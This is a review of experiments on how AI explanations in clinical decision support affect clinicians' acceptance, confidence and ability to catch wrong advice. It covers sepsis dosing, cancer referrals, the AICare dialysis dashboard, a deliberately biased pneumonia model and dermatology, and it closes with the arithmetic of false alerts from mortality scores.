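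### Advice about blood products

The best evidence that explanations increase acceptance is only indirect evidence about mortality scores, because it comes from an experiment on surgical care. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations made decisions on written cases, saw a computer's advice, and could then change their answers. The advice came in three forms: the result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation.

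The average weight of advice rose at each step for every rank of doctor. The published averages imply the group sizes shown here.

| Rank | Clinicians | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 11 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 9 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

For the whole group, that works out at about 0.50, 0.61 and 0.74. Adding SHAP values therefore increased acceptance about as much as attributing an estimate to an algorithm instead of a colleague did in Bruun and colleagues' study. Faculty gave the result the least weight when it came without reasons, and their acceptance increased the most when reasons were added. The fellows' increase could be due to chance, and so could the small increase among doctors in surgical departments (0.48, 0.50 and 0.58).

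Nobody saw the clinical interpretation without the SHAP values. The last step therefore shows the effect of adding an interpretation to a SHAP display, but a sentence or two of clinical reasoning might have been as effective on its own.

Whether the extra acceptance was good depends on whether the advice was right. The abstract mentions no deliberately wrong advice, and the averages do not separate good advice from bad. If all the advice was right, the clinicians who moved further toward it made better decisions, and the explanations helped them. But acceptance would then not show whether clinicians had checked the SHAP values or were simply impressed by the chart. If some of the advice was wrong, part of the increase may have been over-reliance.

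In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians only correct advice. Those who did not specialize in reading X-rays benefited considerably when the advice came with an explanation. Explanations can therefore help less specialized doctors reach a correct answer, but the experiment did not test whether the same doctors would have rejected wrong advice.

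### Sepsis doses and cancer referrals

Other experiments found that the advice affected clinicians' decisions but adding an explanation did not. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to each set doses of intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 written cases of sepsis. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestions with a simple display of the most important features.

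The researchers compared the doses with those of doctors who had seen the same patient without advice. Fluid doses differed from theirs by an average of 90 milliliters an hour when doctors saw only the AI's suggestion, and by 85 when they also saw an explanation. The difference for the other drug was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors took about 79 seconds per case with the suggestion alone and 83 with the explanation, which suggests they didn't study the explanations for long.

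The doctors later rated how useful the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Trainees gave an average rating of 2.2 and senior doctors 2.0. These ratings were unrelated to how closely each doctor had followed the explained suggestions.

Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the null result. The suggestion alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. The feature display may have been too basic, or the doctors may have fallen into a habit of using or ignoring it as they worked through the cases. Some doctors also commented that the listed features made little physiological sense. The design may also have hidden a small effect, because the doctors gave only one answer per case and the researchers had to compare different doctors, who vary widely in how they treat sepsis. There is no agreed correct dose, so the experiment can't show whether the AI's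 influence was good for patients.

Bence Pálfi and coworkers tested a chart with general practitioners in 2023. The chart showed how much each feature counted toward a patient's cancer risk, but it increased neither trust in the algorithm nor use of its advice, according to *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024). Pálfi's team suspected that the doctors found the chart hard to understand.

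Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, gave half of their 157 general practitioners general information about a cancer risk algorithm, including how it was built and tested and how accurate it was. Those doctors came to view the algorithm more favorably, but the information made no discernible difference to their decisions. Across the whole group, doctors changed their inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time after seeing the score, and reversed their decision only 3% of the time.

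A later experiment helps explain why decisions are harder to change than beliefs. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, gave 200 general practitioners nine cases each. After seeing the algorithm's estimate, the doctors left their risk rating unchanged 65% of the time and their referral answer unchanged 75% of the time. The best predictor of referral was how much a doctor thought referral benefits patients, and the algorithm did not significantly weaken the influence of such values. Two doctors can agree that a patient's risk is 4% but disagree about whether that is high enough to refer, and a list of the features behind the estimate doesn't help settle that disagreement.

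Wording may partly explain the contrast with the blood-product experiment. Rago and colleagues showed medical students and members of the public different explanations of the same cancer predictions. One was a chart of SHAP values. Another showed, either as a chart or in sentences, how far the risk would fall if a single feature returned to a healthy baseline. People said they understood and trusted the second kind more, but when the researchers took format into account, only the version in sentences scored higher than the SHAP chart, so the preference seems to have been mostly for text.

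People can like the written explanations and still misread them. For one invented patient with a predicted cancer risk of 31.9%, the text attributed 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age, 22.1 to indigestion, 17.7 to heavy smoking and 11.3 to loss of appetite, which adds up to more than 110. Each figure is correct, because it is the fall in risk from changing that feature alone, but a reader who takes the figures as shares of the total will be badly confused.

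The clinical interpretation in the blood-product experiment may have had a similar advantage over a chart. That can't be the whole explanation, because SHAP values alone also increased acceptance there. The faculty gave the result alone a weight of only 0.34, so their acceptance may have had more room to increase than the sepsis doctors' did. The tasks and clinicians also differed, and nobody has tested the same explanation in both kinds of experiment.

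### The AICare user study

Zhu and colleagues tested AICare, the dashboard for dialysis patients and pregnant women, with 16 clinicians ranging from medical students and nurses to chief physicians. Thirteen worked in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics. Each assessed ten real cases in a quiet office, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same records. For each case, they chose one of four risk bands and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

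The study compared the whole dashboard with no dashboard, so a clinician who felt more confident might have been responding to the percentage, the risk trajectory, the feature list or the generated text. The clinicians answered each case only once, so weight of advice can't be calculated and the results can't show who changed their mind.

The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the dashboard had no effect.

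| Measure | Clinicians | Static summary | AICare | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 0.018 |
| Time per case | 12 | 113 seconds | 118 seconds | 0.774 |
| Accuracy, all | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 0.619 |
| Accuracy, senior clinicians | 5 | 56.0% | 80.0% | 0.253 |
| Accuracy, junior clinicians | 3 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 0.580 |

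The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire about mental effort, time pressure, frustration and similar burdens. It fell by about six points for juniors and seniors alike. Zhu and colleagues describe the reduction as particularly pronounced among juniors, but only its statistical significance differed between the groups. A six-point drop is still a real benefit if it holds up, since reading years of laboratory results from a table is tiring.

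The accuracy figures come from eight clinicians at one hospital in Xuzhou. Each judged five cases per condition, and together they got 29 of 40 right with AICare and 25 of 40 without it. With AICare, the seniors' correct answers rose from 14 to 20 out of 25, while the juniors' fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. The juniors' decline is only two answers among three people, which is too little evidence to conclude that the dashboard helps experts but misleads beginners. It is also unclear who those three were, because Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having up to five years' experience but list only one such participant at Xuzhou.

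The model ranked these ten patients poorly (its AUROC was 0.643, against 0.898 in validation), but its yes-or-no predictions were right for eight of them. Clinicians who used AICare were right 72.5% of the time, so on average they would have done slightly better by copying its prediction every time. Zhu and colleagues do not report clinicians' accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. The seniors may have gained by accepting good predictions, by rejecting bad ones, or by reading the laboratory trends and paying little attention to the prediction.

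In screen recordings of 12 clinicians using the dashboard, seniors hovered over points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and moved more often between the patient's history and current results. Seniors took longer with AICare than without it (132 seconds compared with 114) and juniors took less time (75 compared with 111), but neither change was statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues interpret the seniors' behavior as "adversarial verification" and warn that juniors may accept the output passively. That worry is reasonable, but hovering shows only where the cursor went, and only three of the clinicians were juniors.

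The questionnaire results were also mixed. Clinicians rated their trust in AICare at 5.2 out of 7 and found the risk trajectory its most useful feature, at 83 out of 100. Juniors found the features more useful than seniors did (85 compared with 76) but trusted the system less (4.9 compared with 5.4). AICare's overall usability score was 64 out of 100, and several clinicians complained that the risk chart became messy when they overlaid multiple indicators.

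Clinicians' confidence rose by 0.42 points without a detectable improvement in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues attribute the rise to clinicians being able to check the evidence and confirm their intuition. This fits what the clinicians said, but a clinician whose intuition is wrong can also find support for it in a list of 40 features.

### Checking the reasons against medical knowledge

In interviews, one chief physician told Zhu and colleagues that using AICare was "a process of verification and comparison", in which she checked whether the data agreed with her own reasoning. Another distrusted the model because it prioritized cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, contrary to conventional knowledge. A senior nurse doubted that uric acid deserved so much weight. In one case the generated text named digestive disease as a risk factor when the patient's record showed none, and a doctor said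 nobody could trust a conclusion that contradicted common sense.

The digestive disease was clearly an error, and the doctor was right to reject it. The cystatin C ranking is harder to judge. The model may have learned a quirk of the training data, or it may have found something real that the physician didn't know about. Comparing the ranking with existing knowledge can't show which. Another doctor, who normally looked at albumin and potassium, was more curious. When the model emphasized sodium and parathyroid hormone, she said it "opened up my thinking" and would lead her to read the literature.

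Nagendran and colleagues see a dilemma for designers. A model is most valuable when it finds patterns that clinicians miss, but an explanation that lists unfamiliar patterns is the least likely to persuade them. If clinicians accept only the reasons they already believe, explanations will increase acceptance most when the model adds little to what they know.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Sivaraman and coworkers of AI treatment recommendations for sepsis. Clinicians rated the AI as more useful and felt more confident when it listed the features behind a recommendation. But they tended to accept some parts of the recommendation and set others aside, rather than adopt or dismiss it outright. With a mortality score, a clinician might accept that a patient is getting worse but doubt that her risk is as high as 60%.

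Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred the SHAP chart because it was easy to take in. They valued counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the prediction to change, because these suggested actions. They found the third type, made up of short rules, too superficial. Doctors and nurses in Barda and colleagues' focus groups about their mortality model for children also wanted displays that were easy to read. They asked for supporting information to help them interpret the features, and their needs varied with their role and their knowledge of such models.

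Plausible reasons should reassure a clinician only slightly if the model's wrong predictions often come with plausible reasons too. In an invented example, a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and its reasons look sensible for 72 of those 80 and for 16 of the 20 it gets wrong. Of the 88 predictions with sensible reasons, 72 are right, so seeing sensible reasons should raise the clinician's confidence only from 80% to 82%. Of the 12 predictions with odd reasons, 8 are right, or 67%. Odd reasons therefore justify a second look, but rejecting all 12 predictions would discard twice as many right ones as wrong ones. The real numbers will differ from model to model, and a hospital could estimate them by asking clinicians to judge the explanations for past patients whose outcomes it knows.

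Explanations may also matter less once clinicians know a system well. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They conclude that explanations are critical for establishing initial trust but become less important as users gain experience and learn whether the tool is useful. This is plausible, since few doctors ask how a blood test works once they have used it for years. But none of the 14 had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work, and the study did not follow them over time, so the conclusion rests on their predictions about long-term use.

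They also showed the clinicians two explanation methods that gave different reasons for the same prediction. In one case, the first method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm as the top factor, while the second left it off its list. The clinicians were not greatly concerned, provided the prediction was accurate, as it always was in the interviews. At the bedside, clinicians don't yet know whether the patient will deteriorate, so those who hope to judge a prediction by its reasons have more cause to worry when the reasons depend on the method.

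### What acceptance, confidence and satisfaction can show

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, for example, describes a panel of five clinicians who rated SHAP displays well, but it warns against taking this as evidence of clinical benefit. Many developers don't ask clinicians at all. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% relied on feedback from health professionals. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* adds SHAP to an intensive care mortality model but does not test how clinicians understand or use it.

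Ratings can still help identify, before a trial, a display that people find confusing or won't open. But they are a poor guide to reliance, as the sepsis doctors' ratings showed. In the blood-product experiment, clinicians who reported more trust and satisfaction did accept more of the advice. The two results may be compatible, because adding explanations in that experiment raised all of these scores together, whereas Nagendran and colleagues compared doctors who had all seen the same kind of explanation.

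Confidence is useful when it matches accuracy. A doctor who is sure that a patient is dying may start a difficult conversation sooner but, if wrong, may stop looking for a treatable cause. Average confidence doesn't distinguish these cases, so a study needs to report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, which the AICare study did not do.

Acceptance is a more relevant measure because it records what clinicians do with the advice, but an average can hide the most important difference, which is whether they give correct advice more weight than wrong advice. Suppose a model is right for eight patients out of ten. One doctor gives its advice a weight of 0.7 every time. Another gives it 0.85 for the eight patients it gets right and 0.1 for the two it gets wrong. Both have an average weight of 0.7, but when the model is wrong, the first doctor moves 70% of the way toward its estimate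 and the second moves only 10%. Researchers have to include advice they know to be wrong, and report the weights for correct and wrong advice separately, to find out which pattern an explanation encourages.

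## Do explanations help clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

Researchers can measure over-reliance only if some of the advice is wrong. If all of it is right, a clinician who copies it scores as well as one who checks it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested only correct advice. Marking the relevant spot on the image improved the diagnostic performance of doctors who were not radiologists by 5.7%. The mark may have helped them check the advice or just made it more convincing.

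### Measuring over-reliance

Average accuracy, like average acceptance, can hide over-reliance. In this invented example, clinicians judge 100 cases, and the model is correct on 85 of them.

| What clinicians see | Correct answers when the model is right (85 cases) | Correct answers when the model is wrong (15 cases) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record | 60 | 9 | 69 |
| Record and score | 70 | 7 | 77 |
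| Record, score and explanation | 76 | 3 | 79 |

Adding the explanation raises clinicians' overall accuracy from 77% to 79%. But they answer correctly in only 3 of the 15 cases that the model gets wrong, down from 7 with the score alone. Overall accuracy improves only because the model is usually right. At a hospital where the model was right for 60 of every 100 patients, clinicians who responded the same way would get about six more cases per 100 wrong with the explanation than without it.

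A fair test also needs the clinicians' unaided answers, because clinicians may misjudge the same unusual patients as the model even without its advice. A strict measure counts only the cases where wrong advice overturns a right answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this measure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a model's estimates. The rate was about 7%, and earlier research in other specialties had found 6% to 11%. The model gave no explanations, so these figures show only how often advice without explanations overturns right answers. The measure also misses clinicians who would have corrected their own mistakes if the model had not agreed with them.

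### A pneumonia score that tracked age

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and coworkers tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a badly flawed model. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 American states. They read up to nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

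Clinicians saw the first two cases without a model's advice, according to The Hospitalist. The next six included a model's prediction, three from a standard model and three from a biased one, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The researchers introduced the bias deliberately. They trained one model to predict age, then presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. It gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

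The explanations were heat maps, colored overlays that show which parts of an X-ray the model used most. In the university's examples, the standard model's heat map highlights a relevant area of lung, while the age model's highlights bone outside the lungs, because bone density is a clue to age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the flaw obvious and had expected participants to notice it.

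Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy much more than the standard ones improved it, mostly because clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have (a loss of specificity). The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval rules out a full recovery, but its upper end is nearly two-thirds of the loss, so the university's statement that clinicians "aren't able to catch" bad advice is a little too strong.

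The explanations may have been worth showing. Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the standard model for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. On these estimates, predictions without explanations would do more good than harm if the model behaved like the standard one for at least 80% of patients. With explanations, that threshold falls to 67%. However, both improvements behind the lower threshold could be due to chance, and the heat maps still fell far short of neutralizing the biased model.

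This was a diagnostic task with image explanations, so applying the result to mortality scores is an inference. To spot the error in a heat map, a clinician has to know what the colors mean, see that they fall on bone, and realize that bone has nothing to do with pneumonia. A mortality dashboard would print the word "age", which is easier to read. But age is a good reason to expect a higher risk of death, so a mortality model that had learned little except age would still list a sensible reason first. A clinician might find that flaw harder to spot than a heat map that highlights the collarbone.

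### Feature lists and antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested explanations that look more like the list on a mortality dashboard. They asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and twelve with one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. They attributed each one to a different model so that participants would not form a general view of the models' accuracy.

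For each patient, five specialists had rated 24 drugs as the best choice (1), fair (0.5) or the worst (0). A wrong recommendation ranked a poor drug first, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, or with rules of thumb for prescribing, such as favoring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep. The rest had a placebo explanation, which said only that the model used the patient's diagnosis codes. The placebo made it possible to test whether merely having an explanation has an effect.

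Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice. When the recommendation was wrong, they scored 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the placebo, 0.327 with the prescribing rules and 0.262 with the list of features. Only the score with the feature list was significantly below the unaided score. The difference between the feature list and no explanation could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the list made wrong advice more harmful. But there was no sign that the list helped clinicians catch the error, and it didn't help when the advice was right either (0.397, against 0.394 without it).

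The clinicians also benefited little from correct recommendations. Across all the cases with recommendations, they scored 0.356, almost the same as their score alone. Copying the top recommendation every time would have scored 0.667, even though a third of the recommendations were wrong.

Some participants may not have answered carefully. Jacobs and colleagues recruited them online over two days and gave each a $20 gift card. About 44% described themselves as very or extremely familiar with machine learning, which is surprising in a group of psychiatrists. Participants who reported more familiarity made less accurate choices and were more confident. Careless answers would make it harder to detect an effect of explanations in either direction.

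### Does expertise protect clinicians?

Clinicians need some knowledge of their own to recognize bad advice, so experts should be better at resisting it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this using advice without explanations. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a piece of advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI system. Each doctor received six accurate pieces of advice and two inaccurate ones.

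Radiologists and other doctors both did far worse when the advice was inaccurate, however it was labeled. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the right diagnosis in both cases with inaccurate advice and another 28% in neither. Among the other doctors, 17% were right in both and 42% in neither. Expertise helped, but averaged over these cases, radiologists were still right only about 50% of the time on images they specialize in reading, compared with about 38% for the other doctors.

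Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who missed both cases "susceptible" and conclude that individuals differ widely. Two cases per doctor are too few to support that conclusion. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, 25% would miss both. If the other doctors all had a 38% chance, about 39% would miss both. The observed figures are only slightly higher. Some of these mistakes would also have happened without the advice, but the study can't show how many because no doctor saw the X-rays without it.

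The radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI system, but they were no less likely to follow it. Both groups of doctors were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so they had some sense of when they might be wrong.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) added explanations to the comparison in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The paper was a preprint of an article that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The model was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

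Everyone saw the model's prediction and its stated confidence. Some people saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation written by a large language model. The table shows how much each display changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | All images |
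|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These real data show the same pattern as the invented example. People given written reasons did best on average but worst when the model was wrong. Their average was highest because the model was right five times in six. If it had been right less than about 58% of the time, people would have done better with the prediction alone.

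The language model generated reasons for whatever answer it was given, right or wrong. When the classifier mistook an abnormal but harmless mole for melanoma, the model's explanation included "the shape of one half does not match the other half". That sounds like a clinical finding, but few moles are perfectly symmetrical. When the prediction was right, people also benefited more from poor written reasons than from poor heat maps or poorly matched images, so they can't have been convinced by the quality of the reasoning.

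In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. A model that was correct about 79% of the time raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points. Its wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, with or without explanations. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to a model's errors.

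That conclusion needs a large qualification, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the model, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would have relied on it completely, but her score would not have changed. The lay people started at about 70% on an easier task, so their accuracy could fall much further.

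Because the tasks weren't comparable, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", which the researchers define as being right only when the model was right. This comparison is better, but the measure mixes deference with lack of skill. A physician with an 11.5% chance of a correct diagnosis who ignored the model entirely would miss both of two cases with wrong advice 78% of the time, and would usually count as deferential if she got anything right. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with, since the definition excludes anyone good enough to answer correctly when the model was wrong.

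In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the model against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This is a plausible account of the lay results, but it fits the physicians less well because the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong.

Physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy much more closely when they had written reasons than when they worked without the model (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08), and this benefit persisted when the model was wrong. The written reasons didn't improve their answers, but they may have helped physicians recognize which answers were unreliable, which would be useful when deciding whether to ask a colleague, for example. When the model was wrong, written reasons had the opposite effect on lay people, making their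 confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

More experienced pathologists also depended less on the model in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. With AICare, the dialysis dashboard, senior clinicians became more accurate and juniors less accurate, but both changes could have been due to chance.

### One display, opposite effects

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine British sonographers and one obstetric doctor to look at 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads and estimate by eye how far along each pregnancy was. Sonographers normally take measurements for this, so none of the participants was an expert at it. They first worked alone, then at least a day later with the model's estimate, and at least a day after that with its estimate and an explanation. The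 explanation matched parts of the image with parts of earlier images of fetuses whose age was known.

The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, though the last improvement could easily be chance. With explanations, six participants improved, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. None of the characteristics the team examined, including age, experience and prior opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. Participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful had generally improved.

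The two participants who improved most seem to have used the display differently. One went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%. The other went from 29% to only 37%, and remarked that the model was sometimes "completely off". Since the model's average error was 9.4 days, deferring to it was a good strategy here. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that anyone had become better at spotting its mistakes. One participant who got worse said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

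Nicolson and colleagues therefore measured reliance directly, using a definition suited to numerical estimates. A participant relies on the model if her second estimate is closer to the model's than her first was. She over-relies if she does this when the model's estimate was no closer to the truth than her first, and under-relies if she doesn't do it when the model's estimate was closer. Everything else is appropriate reliance.

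By this measure, 65.8% of responses were appropriate with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation. This was not a detectable change, but confidence rose slightly. With explanations, these clinicians ignored a better estimate (under-reliance) about twice as often as they accepted a worse one (over-reliance).

The definition can count an improved estimate as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 200 days, the sonographer says 210 and the model says 185. If she changes her estimate to 200, she is exactly right, but this counts as over-reliance because the model's error was larger than hers. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that they are judging whether it was reasonable to move toward the model's estimate, not whether the answer improved. The method also requires a known true value, which mortality scores lack, so researchers would have to introduce errors deliberately, for example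 by giving the model another patient's laboratory results.

### Where doctors look when advice is unsafe

If explanations help clinicians catch errors, clinicians should study them more closely when something seems wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), who also ran the sepsis-dose experiment, tested this with eye-tracking glasses in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. They put 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. Each doctor examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a safe or an unsafe recommendation with four explanations beside it, one of them about mortality.

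The doctors noticed the unsafe advice. Their eyes rested on the screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, and almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew about 94 looks in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones. That difference could be due to chance, and the researchers say they had too few participants to detect a modest effect.

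Doctors' opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide to their behavior. They rated the panel of similar training cases well below explanations in general, but looked at it about six times as often as its size on the screen would predict. They looked at feature importance, the explanation most like the list on a mortality dashboard, about three times as often as its size would predict, the lowest ratio of the four explanations.

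Another simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), had a similar result. Doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, though not always, and again looked at the explanations no more when the recommendation was unsafe. Some followed an unsafe recommendation after a human colleague spoke up for it. The doctors seem to have recognized dangerous doses because they knew what a reasonable dose was. A wrong mortality score is harder to recognize this way, because a predicted risk of 35% doesn't look obviously wrong when it should be 15%.

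### Do explanations expose errors or just persuade?

If explanations expose errors to clinicians who know enough to recognize them, adding an explanation should make clinicians more accurate when the advice is wrong. If clinicians find explanations persuasive whatever their quality, adding one should help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong. The table compares explained advice with the same advice unexplained. Differences are in percentage points, except for the antidepressant study, where they are in hundredths of the score.

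| Experiment | Explanation | Effect when the advice was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and coworkers, hospital clinicians | Heat map | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, prescribers | Feature list | +0.3 | −3.6 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, prescribers | Prescribing rules | −0.4 | +2.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Heat map | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Written reasons | +4.8 | −6.5 |

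Only the last row of the table clearly fits either account. Written reasons persuaded lay people both when the model was right and when it was wrong, and the extra harm when it was wrong was statistically significant. For clinicians, every difference is small enough to be due to chance. So there is only weak evidence that explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice or that they make its effects worse. The experiments do show that wrong advice harms clinicians' decisions and that the explanations tested so far don't reliably prevent this.

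Few researchers have studied whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found 33 studies that measured whether clinicians understood explanations, and 25 of them reported a benefit. Only six studies measured safety. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

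The two accounts are compatible, since an explanation could help one reader notice one kind of error and persuade another reader to accept a different kind. Readers are most likely to notice a mistake when it is visible in the explanation and they know what should be there. This may be why the prescribing rules did slightly better than the feature list. Clinicians can compare a rule with the recommended drug, but a fact from the patient's history is true whether or not the drug suits her.

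Readers are more likely to be persuaded by an explanation when they have no firm view, when it is written in fluent prose, and when they are in a hurry. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists gave the model's estimates more weight under time pressure. They didn't abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth.

One way to separate the accounts is to keep the advice the same and scramble the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on insulin dosing advice. The researchers randomly shuffled the features and their contributions, had experts check that the result made no clinical sense, and showed it to doctors without telling them it had been shuffled. If doctors accept advice as readily with scrambled explanations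 as with real ones, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

### What this implies for mortality scores

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in a mortality score and compared clinicians' decisions with and without an explanation. The AICare study came closest because it included patients the model got wrong, but it had no group that saw the score alone. Papers on explained mortality models usually describe how researchers built the model and computed the explanation. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, a typical example that covers children with sepsis, adds SHAP because clinicians may find it hard to accept a model they can't interpret. But a display that makes clinicians more likely to accept the score could have the same effect when the score is wrong.

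From the experiments on other tasks, we can guess that doctors would catch a mistyped value fairly easily in a feature list. Unlike the heat maps, the list names the measurement, and the doctor knows what values to expect for it.

A list of reasons is much less help when the model has the correct inputs but gives them too much weight. If a frail patient's true risk is 20% but the model's score is 45%, the listed reasons will look sensible, and nothing on the screen will show that the score is too high.

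Generated text is the most worrying element. AICare's language model receives the risk estimate and writes a clinical account to match, much as the language model in the skin experiment wrote reasons for whatever diagnosis it received. If the estimate is wrong, the text will probably still read like a competent colleague's note. A kidney specialist who has followed the patient for years can check the text against what she knows, but a doctor covering for her has less to check it against and is more likely to need the dashboard.

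## What errors do mortality and deterioration alerts produce?

In the experiments on written cases and images, researchers mostly chose how much of the advice would be wrong. In a hospital, the share of wrong alerts depends on how rare the predicted event is and on the alert threshold. Death and sudden deterioration are rare enough that even a fairly accurate model usually produces more false alerts than correct ones.

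### The arithmetic

Suppose a model covers 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will die within the prediction period. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50. Its specificity, the share of survivors it leaves unflagged, is 90%, so it also flags 95 of the 950 survivors.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Patients who survive | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

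Of the 135 flagged patients, 40 die, so the positive predictive value is about 30%. A flagged patient is about six times as likely to die as the average patient, but will probably survive. Another ten patients die without having been flagged.

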